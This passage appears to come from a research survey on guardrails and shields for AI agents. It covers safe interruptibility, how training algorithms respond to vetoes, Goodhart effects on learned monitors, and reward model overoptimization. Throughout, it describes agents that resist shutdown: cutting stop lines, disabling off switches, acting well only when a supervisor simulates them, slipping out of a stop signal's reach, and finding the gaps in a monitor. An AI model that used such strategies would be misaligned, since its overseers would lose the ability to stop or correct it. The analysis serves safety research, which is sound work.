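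To test the predictions, Zhao and colleagues gave seven models the beginnings of recorded runs and asked whether a later action would break a rule. The models predicted up to six actions ahead on digital tasks and three on household tasks, counting the current action as the first. Several models recognized a much smaller share of the risky actions beyond the current one, though their overall accuracy held fairly steady. Accuracy is misleading here because most actions are harmless. If one action in 20 is risky, a predictor that never warns is right 95% of the time. The predictor also has a harder task than a classical shield, because it has to guess what the agent will do next, while the shield considers every action the agent could take.

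The last set of tests altered the guardrail's feedback. When the researchers replaced the explanation with irrelevant text but kept the decision to allow or block, Qwen's safety score rose from 85.1 to 88.6 and its completion score fell from 82.4 to 71.9. They conclude that agents don't reliably use the content of predictions. This matters less for a shield that blocks actions than for a guardrail that only gives advice, because a block works whether or not the agent understands it. As in the VeriGuard experiment, the explanation mainly helped the agent complete its tasks.

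They also reversed the predictor's ratings, so the guardrail blocked actions rated safe and allowed those rated risky. Qwen's safety score rose to 90.1, while its completion score fell to 13.7. Gemini scored 100.0 on safety and 4.7 on completion. Since most actions are harmless, the reversed guardrail presumably blocked most of what the agents tried to do, leaving them few chances to break rules. A high safety score is therefore weak evidence that a guardrail works unless the agent also completes its tasks.

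Better predictions of the next step may not be enough. In one test, the guardrail ran each action in a separate copy of the environment and checked the actual result. Qwen's safety score was 84.7, about the same as with ordinary predictions. An action can pass such a check and still enable a later violation.

The predictor can also rate the same action differently when the agent proposes it again. In one household run, an agent had to pour water into a mug beside a live power strip. The guardrail blocked the action and recommended switching off the strip, but the simulation didn't allow that. When the agent proposed pouring again, the predictor rated the risk at 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7, although the strip was still live. The guardrail let the agent pour, and the run failed its safety check. A shield based on a computed winning region would have returned the same result both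 times.

### What this means for shutdown avoidance

Shutdown avoidance may also happen through many steps that each look harmless. Suppose the server agent moves a service to a new machine. It copies the files, starts the service and switches the users over, then retires the old machine a week later. If the old machine was the only one running the stop program, the operators can no longer stop the agent. A predictor that forecasts six actions ahead would probably detect no problem when the move begins.

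It is enough for the guardrail to recognize and block the last step. A hand-written rule could forbid the agent from retiring any machine that runs the stop program until a replacement has passed a test. As with the cut stop line, the rule would treat the loss of the stop program as the violation. Such rules work for the parts of a stop mechanism that designers can list. A learned predictor may add some protection for parts they overlook, but DreamGuard's results on unfamiliar benchmarks suggest that it would miss many cases.

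Copying is harder because, as explained earlier, the guardrail has to block the transfer itself, and that is the harmless-looking step.

None of these six papers reports a test on shutdown avoidance. Their benchmarks cover planted instructions, data leaks, risky code, household accidents, traffic violations and overspending. Repeating the SurvAIval experiment with a guardrail in place could fill the gap. A guardrail might stop agents from acting directly on the mechanism that would remove them, but a veto on tool calls wouldn't help with the more common cases, in which agents argued or delayed. An AgentSpec rule could, however, carry out the shutdown itself once the order arrives.

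## How learning agents respond to having their actions vetoed

If an agent is still in training, a veto affects more than the action it blocks. Ray's experiments showed that blocking an action changes what the agent proposes later in the same run. Over many runs, vetoes can also change the policy, in ways that depend on the training algorithm.

### Algorithms that ignore interruptions

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains on half of the robot's trips outside, and a person then shuts it down and carries it indoors, so it earns nothing. A trip outside is therefore worth at most 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay inside, although its operators consider the outdoor work more important.

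Their solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's policy, not as part of its surroundings:

INT(π)(a | h) = θ · I(h) · π_INT(a | h) + (1 − θ · I(h)) · π(a | h)

Here h is the history so far, π is the robot's own policy, and π_INT is the policy it follows while interrupted, such as standing still. I(h) is 1 if the situation calls for an interruption and 0 if it doesn't (values in between are possible), and θ is the probability that the interruption takes effect. As *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out, this formula makes any policy interruptible, but it may change what the agent learns. Safe interruptibility is the stronger requirement that, despite the interruptions in training, the agent ends up with a policy that would be optimal if nobody interrupted it again.

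Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, differ in this respect. Both keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward from taking action a in state s. After each step, they move the estimate toward a target that depends on the reward r and the next state s′:

- Q-learning: r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)
- Sarsa: r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next

Suppose the stop command in the corridor replaces the robot's "drive on" with "halt". Whenever the robot actually drives on from the checkpoint, it reaches the goal, so Q-learning values driving on at 1 and halting at 0. Its target uses only the larger value, so reaching the checkpoint is worth 1 whether or not the line works, and the robot gains nothing by cutting it. Sarsa's target averages over the stops, so it values the checkpoint at 0.5 with the line intact and 1 with the line cut, and the robot learns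 to cut the line.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. They also show that Sarsa becomes safely interruptible with a small change, which is to compute its target with an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one the interruption imposed. However, an agent with no incentive to avoid interruption can still do so by accident. With slight discounting, the Q-learning robot goes up the ramp once for the parcel and then drives on, so without a shield it cuts the line on one run in five.

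An agent's response to a veto also depends on which action its algorithm records. Leike and colleagues tested Rainbow, a form of Q-learning that uses a neural network, in the off-switch gridworld described earlier, where a button disables the interruption. Rainbow left the button alone, but they had to change the program to record the action the interruption imposed instead of the one the agent had proposed. If the corridor robot recorded "drive on" each time the operators halted it, its estimate for driving on would fall to 0.5, and cutting the line would again increase its estimated reward.

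The proof for Q-learning requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let θ approach 1 only gradually, so that some interruptions fail. A shield that always vetoes the ramp violates this requirement. But without the shield, the robot would have to cut the line many times to learn that cutting it brings no benefit.

### Modified-action decision processes

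Langlois and Everitt extended this analysis to almost any kind of override. Their modified-action Markov decision process adds one component to the ordinary kind: a function P_A(a | π, s), the probability that action a takes place in state s if the agent's policy is π. Without overrides, this is simply π(a | s). For a shield that allows only the actions in a set C(s), it is

P_A(a | π, s) = π(a | s)/Z if a is in C(s), and 0 otherwise

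where Z is the total probability that the policy gives to the allowed actions. P_A can depend on the whole policy, so the model also covers a supervisor who runs the agent in a simulation before letting it act.

Training can favor two ways of avoiding overrides. An agent can steer toward states with weaker oversight, for instance by cutting the stop line or working where the shield's sensors don't reach. Langlois and Everitt call this an adversarial state incentive. An agent can also shape its policy to satisfy the overseer, such as by behaving well in the supervisor's simulation and badly elsewhere. They call this an adversarial policy incentive.

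Which incentive arises depends on what the training algorithm optimizes. Evolution strategies try out variations of the whole policy and move toward those that earn more. They measure the reward with the overrides in force, so anything that gets around an override counts as an improvement, and both incentives arise. Q-learning instead looks for a solution to the equation

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)]

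P_A does not appear in it. The solution is therefore the same as in an environment without overrides, and neither incentive arises.

Sarsa comes in two versions. Virtual Sarsa computes its target from the next action the policy would choose, and it reaches the same solution as Q-learning. Empirical Sarsa uses the next action actually executed. It accounts for overrides at later steps but chooses its current action as if nobody could override that action. It therefore has an incentive to steer toward weaker oversight but no incentive to satisfy the overseer. Its equations sometimes have no solution.

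Leike and colleagues attributed differences in how algorithms respond to overrides to whether an algorithm learns about the policy it is following ("on-policy", like Sarsa) or the best policy it could follow ("off-policy", like Q-learning). This distinction does not fully explain the differences, because Virtual Sarsa is on-policy and still ignores overrides.

Langlois and Everitt checked their predictions in an environment called Simulation-Oversight. Each episode starts with a choice between a simulated task and a real one, and 10% of the time the agent gets the one it did not choose. In both tasks, it can complete the work as intended or exploit a flaw in the reward function. Completing the work gives a reward of 0 in the simulated task and 2 in the real one, while exploiting the flaw gives 1 and 3. Only the real task has a supervisor, who first simulates the agent's policy and aborts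 the task if the simulated agent exploits the flaw, giving the agent a reward of −3.

Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 training runs. The average rewards in the table follow from the rules above, and the last two columns give results from Leike and colleagues' gridworlds.

| Algorithm | Task chosen | When simulated | In the real task | Average reward | Off switch | Whisky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
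| Q-learning | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit, aborted | −2.6 | Left alone | Drank |
| Virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit, aborted | −2.6 | Left alone | Drank |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulated | Exploits | Tries to exploit, aborted | 0.6 | Disabled | Avoided |
| Evolution strategies | Real | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 | Disabled | Avoided |

An honest agent that chose the real task and completed it would average a reward of 1.8. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa started with this behavior because of how the program broke ties, then moved away from it even though their reward fell. Evolution strategies needed far more training but found the policy with the highest reward, behaving well only when simulated.

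Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and virtual Sarsa arguably the most desirable of the four, despite their low reward, because the flaw in the reward function becomes obvious when the supervisor keeps catching the agent. The corridor's designers could get the same warning from a shield's log. If evolution strategies had trained the robot, a log without vetoes would be harder to interpret, since the robot might be well behaved or might have learned behavior the shield misses.

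In the off-switch gridworld, the two algorithms that ignore overrides left the switch alone, and the other two disabled it. Some virtual Sarsa runs alternated between strategies, probably because the learning rate was fixed.

### The cost of ignoring vetoes

In the whisky gridworld, an agent walks toward gold worth 50 and can drink a flask of whisky worth 5 on the way. After drinking, it acts at random 90% of the time and takes much longer to reach the gold. Q-learning values the whisky as if the agent would walk straight to the gold afterward, so the agent drinks. In the smaller version that Langlois and Everitt tested, every algorithm that avoided the whisky disabled the off switch.

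The indifference is also fragile. Leike and colleagues noticed that Rainbow quickly learned to avoid the whisky if its target included the actual rewards from three steps instead of one. Actual rewards reflect overrides, so the same setting could presumably teach an agent to disable its off switch. Leike and colleagues had to turn off multi-step targets, which are part of standard Rainbow. An engineer who turned them back on to speed up training might not realize that the setting also affects safety.

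Designers can get the right behavior in both gridworlds by choosing which action the algorithm records. It should record the action that took place when the override is a stop command, and the action the agent proposed when the override is damage to the agent. This works only if the override depends on just the current state and the policy's choice there, so it does not cover a supervisor who simulates the whole policy. Someone also has to decide in advance which overrides the agent should ignore.

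An agent that ignores its shield can become useless, depending on which action the shield substitutes. Suppose the program starts every estimate at 2, a common way to encourage exploration, and the shield replaces each trip up the ramp with "wait". The robot never carries out a trip, so its estimate for the ramp stays at 2, and it stands at the junction and keeps proposing the ramp. If the shield instead substitutes "drive on to the checkpoint", the robot still proposes the ramp but does its job.

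Overrides can also cause harm after they end. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) studied simulated drones whose policies keep a running memory of past observations. During an override, the memory keeps updating while someone else steers. When the policy regained control, its memory held less usable information about the task, and the risk of collision was higher. The researchers then designed three policies whose memory accounts for the interruption. The best of them had 74% fewer collisions after interruptions than the standard policy and did no worse on uninterrupted flights. An agent may therefore need to register that an override happened, even if its designers don't want it to treat overrides as a penalty.

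### Reward after a correction

When a shield replaces a proposed action, the agent credits the substitute with the reward that follows. Designers still have to decide what reward to give the rejected proposal. Alshiekh and colleagues consider giving it either a penalty or the same reward as the substitute.

If the proposal gets the substitute's reward, a robot that proposes the ramp and ends up at the checkpoint learns that proposing the ramp is worth 0.5, the same as driving on. It has no reason to prefer either, so unsafe proposals are likely to remain in its final policy. Alshiekh and colleagues accept this because the shield will keep correcting them. Without the shield, the robot would go up the ramp whenever it chose that option.

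Punishing the robot for a veto teaches it not to propose the ramp at this junction, but it learns to avoid only actions it has tried. Because the punishment depends on the veto rather than the damage, the robot is not punished for a harmful route that the shield fails to veto. The shield must therefore stay in place under either rule.

Punishments can also hurt performance. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' tests, a robot had to visit two regions of a grid without hitting the walls or a moving opponent. Only the version that proposed three ranked actions at each step and received no punishments found the best path. The others settled on a worse one.

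Under both rules, the agent learns what happens to its proposed actions. Langlois and Everitt would avoid this for a stop command, but Alshiekh and colleagues use it to prove that learning still works. They treat the shield and the environment as one larger Markov decision process, in which any suitable algorithm finds the optimal policy as long as the shield's way of choosing substitutes doesn't change. But that policy exploits every profitable gap in the shield.

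### The nearest unblocked strategy

*Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, argues that such gaps are to be expected. Its main example is an AI system whose goal is to make people happy. The programmers penalize it for giving people heroin, so it plans to use cocaine. After they penalize every drug on a list of banned substances, it looks for a new drug that is not on the list, and later it considers paying people to administer heroin.

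The argument rests on three premises:

- The agent's goal is the same after the ban as before.
- The ban covers only the routes its designers modeled.
- Some route they did not model is nearly as good as the forbidden one.

*Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* gives a reason for the third premise. The agent attempted the forbidden behavior because it scored well, so similar behavior probably scores well too.

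Suppose the corridor's stop line ends at a radio transmitter, which relays the stop command to the robot. A service tunnel outside radio range runs from the junction to the goal, and the extra driving adds a penalty of 0.05. The shield protects the line, but its abstraction doesn't include where the radio signal reaches.

| Route from the junction | Shield's response | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
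| Up the ramp until the line is cut, then through the checkpoint | Veto | 1.1 |
| Through the tunnel | Allow | 0.95 |
| Through the checkpoint with the line intact | Allow | 0.5 |

A reward-maximizing robot takes the tunnel. The line stays intact on every run, so the robot obeys the rule "never cut the line", but no stop command can reach the robot. Tests without the shield would not have revealed the problem, because the robot would have gone up the ramp instead. The tunnel only has to be better than the checkpoint, which it would be at any extra penalty below 0.5, even if it were much worse than the ramp.

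With its goal unchanged, a robot learns to avoid stops only if training counts them as lost reward. A Q-learning robot that records each halt as the action taken values the checkpoint at 1 and the tunnel at 0.95, so it goes through the checkpoint. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies, given enough exploration, would lead the robot into the tunnel. If the tunnel were the shorter route, the Q-learning robot would take it too, simply to drive less.

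A reader of the post on learning patches cites the well-known precedent of Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that designed strategies for a naval wargame. Several times, when rule changes closed off a winning strategy, Eurisko found a similar one.

The post suggests that an agent could learn the general rule behind a series of specific bans. After bans on breaking white, blue and red vases, a cleaning robot might infer that it shouldn't break vases. One commenter argues that neural networks tend to find such rules because they are simpler than a list of colors. Another replies that the wrong rule is sometimes simpler. That is a danger for a stop mechanism, since "stay away from the lever" is simpler than "stay where a stop command can reach you" and fits a ban on the ramp just as well. The author later wrote that they no longer really agreed with the post.

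In a comment on the Arbital article, Paul Christiano agrees that a system maximizing something subject to improvised penalties looks doomed, but concludes that reasonable developers won't build one. A reward-maximizing agent behind an incomplete shield is fairly close to that design.

### When a ban can be complete

The second premise is false if the abstraction covers everything the environment can do and the rule covers every way a stop could fail. The agent then has no open route to find, however well it searches. Arbital's example is tic-tac-toe, where a designer can check every square and be certain that no other square works like the center. In the corridor, the shield would close the tunnel if designers added radio coverage to the map and changed the rule to "stay where a stop command would arrive".

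The map can be imprecise, because designers who don't know where the signal reaches can treat every unsurveyed area as out of range. Arbital similarly recommends listing what the agent may do and blocking everything else. A shield that allows only the main route through the checkpoint would close the tunnel even if nobody had thought about radio range. It would also close harmless shortcuts, and something could still go wrong on the approved route, such as a foil-wrapped parcel blocking the robot's receiver.

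A rule that covers every way of avoiding shutdown is most plausible when the agent has few actions, their effects are easy to list, and the stop mechanism is simple and isolated. A robot with three permitted routes and a stop receiver sealed inside its body might qualify. So might a software agent with a few fixed tools, if none of them can affect the machine that runs the stop program. Such a rule is not plausible for an agent that can write any command, or for one that talks to its operators, since nobody can list every statement that might influence them. Many practical systems fall in between. If their designers leave a gap in the rule, the agent can find it through exploration and learn to use it if doing so is rewarded. Even a complete rule needs a monitor that applies it correctly, and agents can learn to exploit the errors of a learned monitor.

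### Language models trained by policy gradients

Developers usually use policy-gradient algorithms, not Q-learning, for reinforcement learning on language models. After each run, these algorithms make the actions that led to above-average reward more likely and the others less likely. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether such methods can easily be made safely interruptible, and the evidence from small environments is discouraging. Leike and colleagues also tested one such algorithm, A2C, in the off-switch gridworld, and it learned to disable the interruption.

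Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient algorithm, in one small experiment. The agent chose among three actions worth 1, 0 and −1, and an override made each action less likely the more the policy favored it. Evolution strategies learned to favor the worst action and earned 0.55 on average. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa always proposed the best action and earned −0.46. REINFORCE split its proposals almost equally between the two best actions and earned −0.54, so it neither ignored the override nor got around it. Langlois and Everitt left a full explanation to future work.

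Ordinary vetoes of tool calls are simpler to analyze. A language model proposes a tool call, the guardrail denies it, and the denial comes back as text. Policy-gradient training then adjusts the probability of the text the model wrote, including the proposed call, according to the reward for the run. The veto is therefore part of the environment. If vetoes or stops reduce reward, training favors proposals that avoid them, as evolution strategies would. Training doesn't directly reward good behavior in a supervisor's separate simulation, because the simulated actions aren't part of the run. This follows from the form of the update, and experiments on language models would have to confirm it.

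Orseau and Armstrong warn that leaving interrupted runs out of the training data is likely to introduce a bias of its own. For example, suppose a robot in the corridor cuts the line on 10% of its runs, and its developers train it to imitate only the runs that reach the goal. Every run with a cut line reaches the goal, but only half of the others do. If the robot copies the successful runs exactly, its odds of cutting the line double with each round of training, and the rate rises from 10% to 18%, then 31%, then 47%.

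Training on human preferences may work differently. In *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate*, Nath, Graff and Krishnaswamy (2025) studied methods such as direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of responses where a judge preferred one. They prove that the resulting policy is optimal for an environment without overrides, much like the policy Q-learning finds. In their experiments, a group of simulated collaborators could override the model's advice by reinterpreting or disregarding it. A model trained to be robust to these overrides helped the group solve its tasks correctly more often than models that ignored them.

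This theorem offers limited reassurance about shutdown, because the policy is optimal for whatever reward the judges' preferences imply. Judges who compare whole runs and prefer those that finished the task will tend to prefer runs in which no stop took effect. Their ratings then reintroduce the incentive to avoid shutdown.

Language models also respond to vetoes within a single run, without further training. *LEANGUARD* (2026) tested a guardrail whose rules have been checked with the proof assistant Lean, and found that agents often repeated a call it had just denied. Across all models, agents made 983 blocked calls when the guardrail didn't explain its denials and 719 when it did. With explanations, the share of denied actions that an agent later carried out properly, for instance after obtaining a missing confirmation, rose from 5.5% to 9.1% (p = 0.02).

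*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examines similar repetition in small models after a call fails. One of its remedies prevents the model from writing the exact text of the failed call again. The model could still write the same call slightly differently, so the study also counts such variants as repeats. Like a ban on white vases, a ban on exact text can miss close variants, even when the agent is only repeating itself and not trying to get around the ban.

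## What optimization pressure does to learned monitors

Optimization pressure is the tendency of training or search to favor whatever scores well. When an agent must pass a monitor to earn reward, this pressure also favors any forbidden behavior the monitor fails to catch. A classifier that makes few mistakes on a test set may therefore make many more once an agent has been optimized against it.

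### A classifier trained on human vetoes

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues ran the most direct experiment in *Trial without Error* (2017). A person watched an agent learn an Atari game for 4.5 hours, blocked every catastrophic action and substituted a safe one. The team then trained a neural network to imitate the person's decisions, chose a threshold at which it rarely missed a catastrophic action, and let it take over. The agent received a penalty for each blocked action.

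In Pong, the forbidden outcome was moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen. The classifier blocked every catastrophe. It did the same for several other agents, including one that had earlier received rewards for entering the forbidden zone.

Road Runner was harder. The player is a bird chased by a coyote, and the forbidden outcome was dying on the first level. Dying there could raise the agent's score, because a death at the right moment made it replay part of that level, where it could earn more points than on the next one. An early version of the classifier kept deaths rare until about 16 million frames into training. Then the agent learned to get killed by waiting for the coyote in the top right corner of the screen. The classifier didn't recognize this kind of death, and the death rate rose nearly to that of an agent with no protection.

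Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels among the 20,000 training frames and retrained the classifier. The average death rate was 0.005 per frame without protection. With protection, it fell from 0.002 before the corrections to 0.0001 after them, which is still one death every 10,000 frames.

The games differ in how much the classifier had to learn. In Pong, the height of the paddle determines whether a catastrophe has occurred, and 120 labeled catastrophes were enough to train the classifier. In Road Runner, the bird can die in many places, and the training frames showed only some of them. A rule against cutting a stop line resembles the Pong rule if a meter can show whether the line works, but a rule against misleading the operators is much more like the Road Runner rule.

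### A thousand attempts

A miss rate of 0.1% would be excellent for a learned judge. But if an agent makes n independent attempts and the monitor misses each with probability m, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

For m = 0.1% and 1,000 attempts, this is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. It is 9.5% for 100 attempts and 99.3% for 5,000. Keeping the chance at 5% over 1,000 attempts would require a miss rate of about 0.005%.

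Real attempts are often correlated. Suppose a robot proposes the same action 1,000 times in the same situation, and the monitor returns the same result every time. The chance that any attempt gets through is only 0.1%, but if one does, all 1,000 do. The expected number of successful attempts is still 1, as it is when attempts are independent. Correlation makes failures rarer but larger, which is worse if the operators can stop the robot after its first success but not after its thousandth.

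Directed search finds a monitor's gaps faster than random search does. Suppose there are 1,000 ways to cut the stop line, and the monitor always misses one of them and catches the rest. A test that picks ways at random will measure a miss rate of 0.1%. An agent that also picks at random has a 63% chance of finding the gap within 1,000 attempts. An agent that never repeats a failed attempt will find it by then, and needs about 500 attempts on average. If training rewards cutting the line, it will then favor that one way, and the miss rate on the agent's actual attempts will climb from 0.1% toward 100%, even though the monitor hasn't changed.

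### Why more optimization can do harm

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example. A system produces three outputs with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%, and true quality of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. A flawed judge scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. It ranks the two common outputs correctly and overrates only the rare one.

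Suppose we use best-of-n sampling, which means drawing several outputs and keeping the one with the highest score. We can calculate the averages from the probabilities.

| Outputs drawn | Average score of the one kept | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| 1,000 | 0.64 | 0.40 |

Drawing a few outputs helps because they usually include the best one. But the bad output turns up in 87% of sets of a hundred draws, and the judge ranks it first whenever it appears.

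This decline depends on whether the monitor's errors favor something that optimization can reach. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a judge that adds the same constant to every true score. Every number is wrong, but the judge still ranks the outputs perfectly, so selecting by its scores does no harm.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the rise and fall geometrically. It represents a policy by its occupancy measure η, a list of how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. The expected return is η · R, the sum of each frequency times its reward. The possible occupancy measures form a solid with flat sides, and each reward function defines a direction across it. Training follows the proxy reward R₁, which lies at an angle to the true reward R₀.

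A walker in a fenced field wants to go north but follows a compass that points 60° east of north. In the open, each meter walked takes the walker half a meter north. At a fence that runs from northwest to southeast, the walker turns southeast because that still makes some progress in the compass's direction, but each meter now takes the walker 0.7 meters south. If the compass were only 30° off, the walker would turn northwest at the fence and keep moving north.

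If the designer knows that the angle is at most θ, training can stop in time. The rule is to stop when

(gain in proxy return) / (distance moved in η) < sin(θ) · ‖R₁‖

where ‖R₁‖ is the length of R₁, measured only along directions in which policies can differ. In the field, that length is 1. The walker's gain by the compass is 1 per meter in the open and 0.26 along the fence. For θ = 60°, the threshold is 0.87, so the walker stops at the fence. The rule is cautious, however. With the better compass, the threshold is 0.5 and the gain along the fence is again 0.26, so the walker stops there too, although going on would have led north.

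Karwowski and colleagues ran experiments in many small environments, and the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of them. The stopping rule prevented all of these falls, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. If the designer underestimates the angle, the rule may give no protection at all. To estimate this angle for a shutdown monitor, someone would have to check what really happened on a range of runs, including some where the agent avoided shutdown.

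### How the errors are distributed

Another line of theory concerns how often a judge makes very large errors. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) write the score as M = G + ξ, where G is the true value and ξ is the error. They ask what happens to G as we keep only options with higher and higher scores.

If the true value G and the error ξ are independent and normally distributed, selection keeps helping, because extreme errors are so rare that a very high score usually comes with a high true value. If the variance of G is four times that of ξ, for example, each extra point of score corresponds to an average gain of 0.8 points in true value. If G instead has an upper limit and the errors follow a power law, which makes extreme errors much more common, the true value first rises with selection, then falls back to where it would have been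 without selection. This happens because only a huge error can produce a huge score, so a huge score gives no information about G.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough limit from this. When errors follow a power law, keeping less than a share √(ρ⁻² − 1) of the options can be counterproductive, where ρ is the correlation between score and true value. For ρ = 0.99, the limit is the top 14%. Safely picking the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995.

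*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that the error ξ is independent of the true value G. The favorable result still holds for normal distributions, as long as G varies more than ξ. But the paper also constructs a case where large errors occur mainly when G is close to its minimum of 0. Selection then drives G toward 0, roughly as (η/m)ᵇ⁻¹, where m is the lowest score we accept, η (here just a number) is the smallest possible error, and a larger b means that extreme errors are rarer. At m = 10η, the formula gives 0.01 for b = 3 and 0.0001 for b = 5, so selection lowers G more when the judge makes fewer extreme errors.

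A designer therefore needs to know in which situations large errors occur, as well as how common they are. The indicator lamp described earlier is wrong exactly when someone has damaged the cable beyond the sensor, so its errors coincide with the outcome it should reveal.

Ordinary tests provide little evidence on either question because they contain few extreme cases. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and conclude that the optimization of general-purpose AI needs a principled limit. Their premise is plausible for vague goals such as satisfying human preferences, but less convincing for a stop line, because operators can run a stop drill every few thousand episodes and halt training when the robot first fails one. They would find the breaking point only after crossing it, but that may be soon enough on a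 test track.

### Over-optimized reward models

The largest body of evidence concerns reward models, which are neural networks trained to predict which of two outputs a person would prefer. Developers use their scores as a reward when training language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect of optimizing too far for these scores. Human judgments are expensive, so they used one large reward model in place of people and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then optimized language models against the smaller reward models and scored the results with the large one.

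The true score rose and then fell. It followed simple formulas:

- Best-of-n sampling: d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the optimized policy has moved from the initial one, and α and β depend on the reward model. For best-of-n, the true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. Gao and colleagues fitted this formula to data with up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data made the decline smaller. Gao and colleagues warn that the formulas may fail for models that can deliberately manipulate the reward model, which their own models were too weak to do.

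Recent work shows the same pattern. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), models learned to answer medical questions, and a judge graded their answers against written criteria. On a separate benchmark, the true score peaked at 31.2% around training step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score for the same answers climbed to 72%. In science, the true score fell 22 points from its peak. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy apologized persistently, and training collapsed.

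Training on a learned model's rewards can make a particular failure more common even as the success rate rises, so developers might not notice the problem. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports such a case in a simulated robot arm trained to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The rewards came from Robometer, a model that judges success from camera images. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the rate at which the robot failed by opening the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's own record of success raised the success rate by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, a change within the margin of error. On a real robot, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% of trials after training with Robometer.

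Robometer had looked accurate beforehand, with an AUC of 85% for telling successes from failures. But in most failures the robot achieved very little, and those failures are easy to recognize. Its AUC for telling successes from wrong-drawer failures was 54%, barely better than chance.

A standard formula explains this. When training maximizes a score but has to keep the policy close to the initial one, the best policy multiplies the initial probability of each outcome by exp(score/β), where β sets how strongly the policy is held to the initial one, and rescales the results to add up to 1. An outcome therefore becomes more common if it scores higher than the outcomes it can replace. Opening the wrong drawer can become more common even if it scores lower than success, as long as it scores higher than the many runs in which the robot fumbles. In a second task, Luo and colleagues used this rule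 to predict which of three arrangements of blocks would lead the robot to stack the wrong block more often after training. Training raised the share of runs with this mistake from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and didn't raise it in the other two.

A monitor for shutdown avoidance could fail the same way. If it reliably recognizes crude attempts but scores subtle ones almost as highly as good behavior, its overall accuracy will look fine, but training an agent against it will replace crude attempts with subtle ones.

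### Policies that exploit world models

An agent can also exploit a shield's predictions. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes an early example, in which an agent learned to dodge fireballs in the computer game Doom while training entirely inside a learned model of the game. In some runs, it stopped the simulated monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish in midair by moving in ways that have no such effect in the real game.

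Ha and Schmidhuber could make the model's predictions more random by raising a setting called the temperature. Scores are the average number of time steps the agent survived, up to 2,100.

| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

An agent that acted at random survived 210 steps, so the agents with near-perfect scores in the model had learned nothing useful. Randomness in the model made its errors harder to exploit, but too much made the game too hard to learn.

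Better models have not removed the problem. In *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (2026), an agent trained inside a world model to play a battle game with ten heroes. After a certain point in training, its win rate in the real game fell to near zero within a few updates, while the model still showed steady progress. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a planner for a robot arm exploited a model's false prediction that a cube would stick to the arm even when the grasp had missed it.

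*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines exploitation as a case where the model ranks one policy above another that does better in reality. The corridor model described earlier, which is accurate everywhere except on the ramp, would rate "take the ramp until the line is cut" as perfectly safe.

Exploitation isn't universal, either. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual returns on a task where an agent swings up a jointed pendulum. The paper credits a short lookahead and replanning at every step. A shield can also replan at every step, but a short lookahead can miss the danger, as the crossroads result showed.

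### Why few alarms are weak evidence

Research on language models has found that training against monitors of a model's reasoning or internal states can make those monitors less informative. Zhou and Tao (2026) concluded that a near-zero monitor readout is not evidence of behavioral control.

Suppose the operators think there is a 10% chance that a robot has learned to cut its stop line whenever it can, and the monitor never raises a false alarm. If the monitor catches 99% of cuts, one run without an alarm lowers their estimate to 0.1%. If training has left only the kinds of cut that the monitor catches 5% of the time, the same run lowers it only to 9.5%. The log is empty in both cases, so the operators can't tell from it which detection rate applies.

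A stop drill avoids this problem because it tests the line directly. An empty log is stronger evidence when nothing in training depended on the monitor, because the detection rate from earlier tests is then more likely to hold.

### Fixed, trained-against and retrained monitors

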